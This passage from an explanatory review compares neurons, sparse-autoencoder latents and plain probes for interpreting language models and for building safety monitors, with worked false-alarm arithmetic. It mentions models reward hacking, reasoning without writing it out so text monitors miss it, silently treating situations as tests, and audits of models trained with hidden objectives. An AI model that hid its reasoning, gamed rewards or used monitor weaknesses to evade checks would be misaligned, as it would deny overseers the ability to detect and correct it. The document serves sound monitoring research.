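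A neuron can also fire strongly in a rare role. Tigges and colleagues report a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. If such a neuron fired on 1 token in 1,000 and 1% of those firings concerned tornadoes, a reader with 40 random examples of its firings would have a 67% chance of seeing no tornado. The role would occur on 1 token in 100,000, so finding examples of it would take as much text as finding examples of a latent that fires at that rate.

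A neuron's rare role is harder to notice than a rare latent. A latent for tornadoes would have its own entry in the dictionary, so a person who found no examples of it firing would know that something was unexplained. But the neuron already has a good description, "Colorado", which fits 99% of its firings. Sorting firings by the neurons that drive them can expose the second role, as it did here, but only if the sample includes some firings from that role.

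Neurons avoid the usual cause of absorption, because ordinary training doesn't penalise a model for having two neurons active at once. They may still miss cases for other reasons, so they need the same check on labelled examples.

### How the choice of text affects the results

Goodfire's 95% accuracy comes from a comparison with random text, which makes the test easy for neurons and latents alike. A judge could do well with the description "western US states" even if the neuron fired only on Colorado. As with latents, the score also doesn't measure how many predicted firings would be correct in ordinary text, where a neuron may rarely fire.

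The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, argues that explanations of familiar text are the least useful for safety, because people want to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen. It calls for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, the odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The 95% accuracy is for predicting when a neuron fires, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help predict what the model does.

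In mixture-of-experts models, the router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. A neuron that responds to any noun would look like a neuron for French nouns if its expert received only French text. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Routing in Goodfire's model depends much less on which token is being routed, so the same may not be true there.

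*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead found SAE latents much easier to interpret than neurons when a model rated images generated to represent 100 random examples of each. This was a small pilot on vision, and generated images are a different kind of evidence from text that makes a neuron fire. Still, it shows that Cammarata's results on image models can't be assumed to hold for every model and method.

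### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Even if every neuron had a good label, someone would still have to work out how the neurons produce an answer together. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the answer to 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. But changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer, although its label fitted the expected reasoning just as well.

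The same study found that a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. But the 23 selected neurons are only 9% of those traced for one short question, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts.

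Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) doubt that neurons are the right parts to study. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they argue that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They also point out that neurons and latents both interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. As a result, two readable units can have a strong connection that does nothing useful or even harms the model's predictions. A person who followed every strong connection would trace steps that the model doesn't need.

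Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, holding that the residual stream probably compresses many concepts into few dimensions but the MLP neurons don't. If so, neurons could replace a dictionary for the MLP, but anyone reading the residual stream directly would still need an SAE or a probe, and would have to choose how sparse to make the SAE. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary with the MLP's neurons, which few recent studies of circuits have done.

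## Building and judging a safety monitor

The simplest way to monitor a language model is to read what it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. Developers increasingly doubt that this will be enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads activations could still catch a problem that never appears in the text.

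Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully explaining how networks compute, by breaking them into readable components. According to Lindsey, it now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

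Some companies already build such monitors with probes. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes on activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and then people. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score.

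### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a monitor covers 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It uses one latent, which fires on 80% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the others. It catches 80 harmful conversations and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is

80 / (80 + 1,000) = 7.4%

The latent's precision is low because there are about 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If 5% of the conversations were harmful, its precision would be 98%.

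Now suppose the dictionary splits the harmful behaviour among 20 narrow latents, such as one for picking locks and one for disabling burglar alarms. The monitor raises an alarm when any of them fires. Together they catch 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, but each one also fires on 0.1% of the harmless ones. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless conversation is

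1 − 0.999²⁰ = 1.98%

This gives about 19,800 false alarms and a precision of 0.5%. The 20 latents catch 15 more harmful conversations than the single latent did, but they raise about 1,250 more false alarms for each additional conversation caught. If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, checking them all takes more than 660 hours, compared with 36 for the single latent.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If all 20 latents fired wrongly on the same conversations, the total would still be only 1,000 false alarms. Splitting may also divide the original latent's false alarms among the pieces, which leaves the total unchanged. Fragmentation raises the total when each narrow latent adds new false alarms, and the only way to tell whether this happens is to run the whole group on harmless conversations and count them.

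Long conversations make a low false-alarm rate harder to achieve, because the latent can fire by mistake on any token. To keep the false-alarm rate at 0.1% for conversations of 1,000 tokens, the latent can misfire on only about one token in a million, if the mistakes are scattered evenly. The average latent in the Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 1 million fires on 1 token in 9,800. If every firing counted as an alarm, it would flag about 10% of these conversations. A monitor for rare behaviour therefore needs a very rare signal, even though rarity makes a latent harder to describe.

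### Reducing the false alarms

One remedy is to ignore firings below a threshold. To bring the 20 latents back to about 1,000 false alarms in total, each threshold must be high enough that its latent fires on only 1 in 20,000 harmless conversations. The higher thresholds will also miss some harmful conversations. If recall fell from 95% to 85%, precision would be 85 / 1,085, or 7.8%, and the group would still be slightly better than the single latent. Below 80% recall, it would be worse.

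Choosing a threshold takes few labels, because 99.99% of ordinary conversations in this example are harmless. The builder can run the monitor on ordinary traffic and raise the threshold until alarms are rare enough. But confirming at 95% confidence that one latent's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

Another option is to require at least two of the 20 latents to fire. If the latents make mistakes independently, this would reduce false alarms to about 190, but it would miss conversations that set off only one latent, such as one entirely about picking a lock.

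A probe over the grouped latents is more flexible. It multiplies each latent's value by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀

The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a single threshold. Several weak signals can add up to an alarm, and a latent that often fires by mistake can get a small weight. The probe could also include a latent with a negative weight, such as one for locksmith training. Because there is only one threshold, the builder can hold the whole group of latents to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however many it contains.

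Low precision is also easier to accept if people don't have to check every alarm. The 20 latents flag only 2% of all conversations, so a reviewing model like the one in OpenAI's system would have far fewer conversations to process. Suppose this model correctly dismisses 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones. People would see about 86 harmful conversations and 200 harmless ones, a precision of 30%. The reviewing model can't recover the five harmful conversations that the latents missed, so the first stage needs high recall more than high precision.

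A monitor with 95% overall recall could still miss every case of one subtype of harm, if that subtype makes up 5% of the cases. The builder therefore needs labelled examples of each subtype. If the monitor catches all 59 examples of a subtype, we can be 95% confident that its recall on that subtype is at least 95%, so testing 20 subtypes takes 1,180 examples. If the subtypes are equally common, a million conversations contain only five examples of each, and finding 59 of each would take almost 12 million conversations. In practice, people will have to write or generate most of the examples, and they should vary the wording, because latents can stop firing when a text is reworded.

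### Latents compared with plain probes

Anyone with enough labels to train a probe on SAE latents can also train one on the full activation, and either probe could do better. If a few latents track the concept, a probe restricted to them has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. But the SAE computes the latents from the activation, so they can't carry more information about the text than the activation does, and they usually carry less.

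In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a tweet sounds happy. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the full activations.

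A practitioner would try several methods and keep the one that did best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this process with and without SAE probes as an option. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new test data. They also made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or mislabeling some examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

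SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In one task, a single latent could recognise English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5), because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase. A reader couldn't predict this failure from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

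A monitor usually has to examine a whole conversation, and the benefit of using latents for this shrinks when ordinary probes can also use every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's highest value across all the tokens, SAE probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could learn which tokens to attend to. Another group found that SAE probes were better on safety-related tasks, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that it compared them only with ordinary probes that read a single token.

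These experiments are weaker evidence about rare harm than the number of tasks suggests. The rarest class made up 5% of the examples, 500 times the rate of harm in the monitoring example. The researchers also scored probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, while a monitor for rare harm can use only the strictest ones. The table shows what different AUCs would mean for the million conversations if the scores of harmful and harmless conversations followed bell curves of equal width.

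| AUC | Harmful conversations caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22 of 100 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 58 of 100 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 90 of 100 | 8% |

Small differences in AUC near the top of the scale can therefore matter a lot. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and two probes with the same AUC can have very different recall at a strict threshold. A developer choosing between latents and a plain probe should compare their recall at the false-alarm rate acceptable for the monitor.

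### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on a task much closer to safety monitoring, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards) that the probes had not seen. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something innocent with it, such as repeat it in capitals.

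- A probe on the full activation was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- The best single latent from the original SAEs was much worse and couldn't even fit the training prompts.
- A probe over about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap to the ordinary probe.
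- A probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

The last result suggests that grouping more latents would not have been enough. The reconstruction combines the output of every active latent, so if a probe does worse on it, the SAE must have lost information the probe needs.

The ordinary probe's near-perfect result doesn't show that it would raise few enough false alarms in use. Even if all 3,850 test prompts had been harmless and the probe had flagged none of them, the test could only have ruled out a false-alarm rate above about 0.08%. At that rate, a million conversations could produce about 800 false alarms.

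Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the ordinary probe combines many concepts. Or the model may represent it as a single concept, and the SAE may have failed to learn it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way the latents were unsuitable for this task.

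Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was not a fair test of SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect set of latents might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, because there was never a strong reason to think depending on fewer concepts would help. A fairer test, in Marks's view, would let a person read the latents' descriptions and exclude those irrelevant to the task. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

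Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to what Marks suggested. They had one language model describe the eight most useful latents for each of three tasks and another rank those latents by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on unfamiliar text, by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, recognising politicians, the probe needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the unfamiliar text, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

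After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating strange behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues published in December 2025, describes a broader change that followed, away from ambitious reverse engineering of models and towards problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

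### Detectors that need no labels

Without labelled examples, you can't train an ordinary probe, but you can still choose a latent or neuron just by reading descriptions.

In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested this with the models' own neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

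Neurons chosen this way could therefore serve as a first detector while labels are scarce. People could review and label the conversations it flags, then train an ordinary probe on them. However, the only harmful conversations in that training data would be ones the first detector caught. If it missed a whole subtype, the new probe would have no examples of it unless someone added them from elsewhere.

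Some behaviour may be hard to label however much effort goes into it. In Marks's example, a model might be telling people what it believes or what they already believe. Both produce the same answer whenever the person is right, so a label for the answer doesn't show which occurred. A readable unit for "what this person believes" might distinguish them. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put enough effort into collecting data that distinguishes the two behaviours.

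### Whether explanation scores predict usefulness

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are more useful for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its activations. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three models, five SAE types and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

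For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents and had a language model give each resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which one bad rating pulls down sharply. A text rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average is about 1.3.

They then compared the SAEs in pairs using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is the share of pairs in which the SAE with the better explanation score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Across all 90 SAEs the coefficient was 0.298, so if there were no ties, the SAE with the better explanation score would steer better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship varied with L0.

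| L0 | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs in which the more readable SAE steers better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and the coefficient is clearly different from zero only at an L0 of 50. The table shows how well explanation scores predict steering at each L0, but not which L0 steers best.

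Wang and colleagues improved steering by choosing latents for their effect on the model's output. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities, and tried steering with the latents that changed them most. Steering scores averaged 52.5% higher than with the best earlier selection method. Among the latents they chose, explanation scores no longer predicted how well a latent steered the model.

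The study didn't test detection, so it can't show whether readable latents make better monitors. Explanation scores also predict sensitivity too weakly to replace a test on labelled examples.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

Probes and labelled tests require someone to know what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from whether the researcher already knows the concept. Most of the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher picks a concept in advance and tries to detect it, steer with it or remove it, while most of the positive results come from tasks in which the goal is to discover an unknown concept.

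For example, to learn what makes people click on news headlines, one group trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or sorting the headlines by topic, and raters found them more helpful. Applied to human ratings of chatbot answers, the same method showed that raters often preferred toxic answers, which a developer would want to know before training a chatbot on those ratings.

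An unreliable latent does less damage in this kind of work. Suppose a latent for protests fires on only half of the headlines about protests. A monitor built on it would miss the other half. But a person who has read the latent's description can have all the headlines labelled for protests and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the latent again.

Discovering how a model works also depends on narrow latents. Researchers studying how a model writes rhyming couplets found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model started the line ending in that word. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and further experiments confirmed it. A latent that fired on all animals would have been much weaker evidence of a plan to write "rabbit".

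Auditing is the closest safety application. Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which investigators looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs initially seemed to be the best tool, but semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, turned out to be a strong alternative. Marks concluded that the model's training data was easier to understand without interpretability than expected. However, auditors don't always have access to that data, and they can't search it without access.

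SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues find faults in their datasets, but simpler methods have caught up here too. In one dataset, AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human-written text with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same fault with an ordinary probe by checking which tokens it responded to most strongly. A probe reveals only the strongest such pattern, while separate latents can reveal several at once.

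Newer tools may also do this job without a dictionary, which would leave no width or L0 to choose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a test on deliberately misaligned models, AI agents with this tool did better than those using other methods, and some succeeded without access to the training data. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their findings.

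A dictionary can also miss a concept that the model represents. In synthetic data with known concepts, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, though they explained about 71% of the variance. An auditor who finds no latent for deception has therefore learned little about whether the model represents deception.

### Width and L0 for each use

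Discovery, monitoring and steering depend on different properties of a dictionary. The table separates researchers' measurements from the assumptions needed to apply them.

| Use | Suggested setting | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Wide, low to moderate L0 | Wider dictionaries include rarer concepts, and descriptions tend to score better at lower L0 | These settings lead to more useful discoveries |
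| Monitoring with a probe over latents | High L0, any width | Across 113 tasks, probes did better at higher L0, and width mattered little | The same is true for behaviour as rare as 1 in 10,000 |
| Monitoring with one latent | Moderate L0, no wider than necessary | First-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 100, and absorption rose with width | Latents for harmful behaviour behave like those for first letters |
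| Steering | Moderate to high L0, width unknown | Swapping first letters worked best at 75 to 150, and edits to single facts above 400 | The same range suits broader changes in behaviour |

The average explanation score can be a misleading way to choose a dictionary for discovery. Smith and colleagues point out that it gives very frequent latents no more weight than any others. Suppose nobody can interpret 40 of 16,384 latents, and those 40 fire so often that they make up 20 of the 59 latents active on an average token. They would lower the average score by at most 0.24%, but about a third of the latents a person sees on an average token would be unreadable. Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires corrects this.

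For monitoring, the evidence favours a high L0 mainly when a probe can combine many latents, because a monitor that uses a single latent without a threshold raises false alarms on weak firings. For steering, the study by Wang and colleagues can't guide the choice of SAE width, because all its SAEs had the same width. There is better evidence for selecting latents by their effect on the output than for any particular L0.

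An auditor may need more than one of these settings. They could search a wide, sparse dictionary and find a latent for requests to delete activity logs. To monitor for that behaviour, they could collect labelled examples, including ones where the latent doesn't fire, and train a plain probe on the full activations. The monitor wouldn't depend on the dictionary's width or L0.
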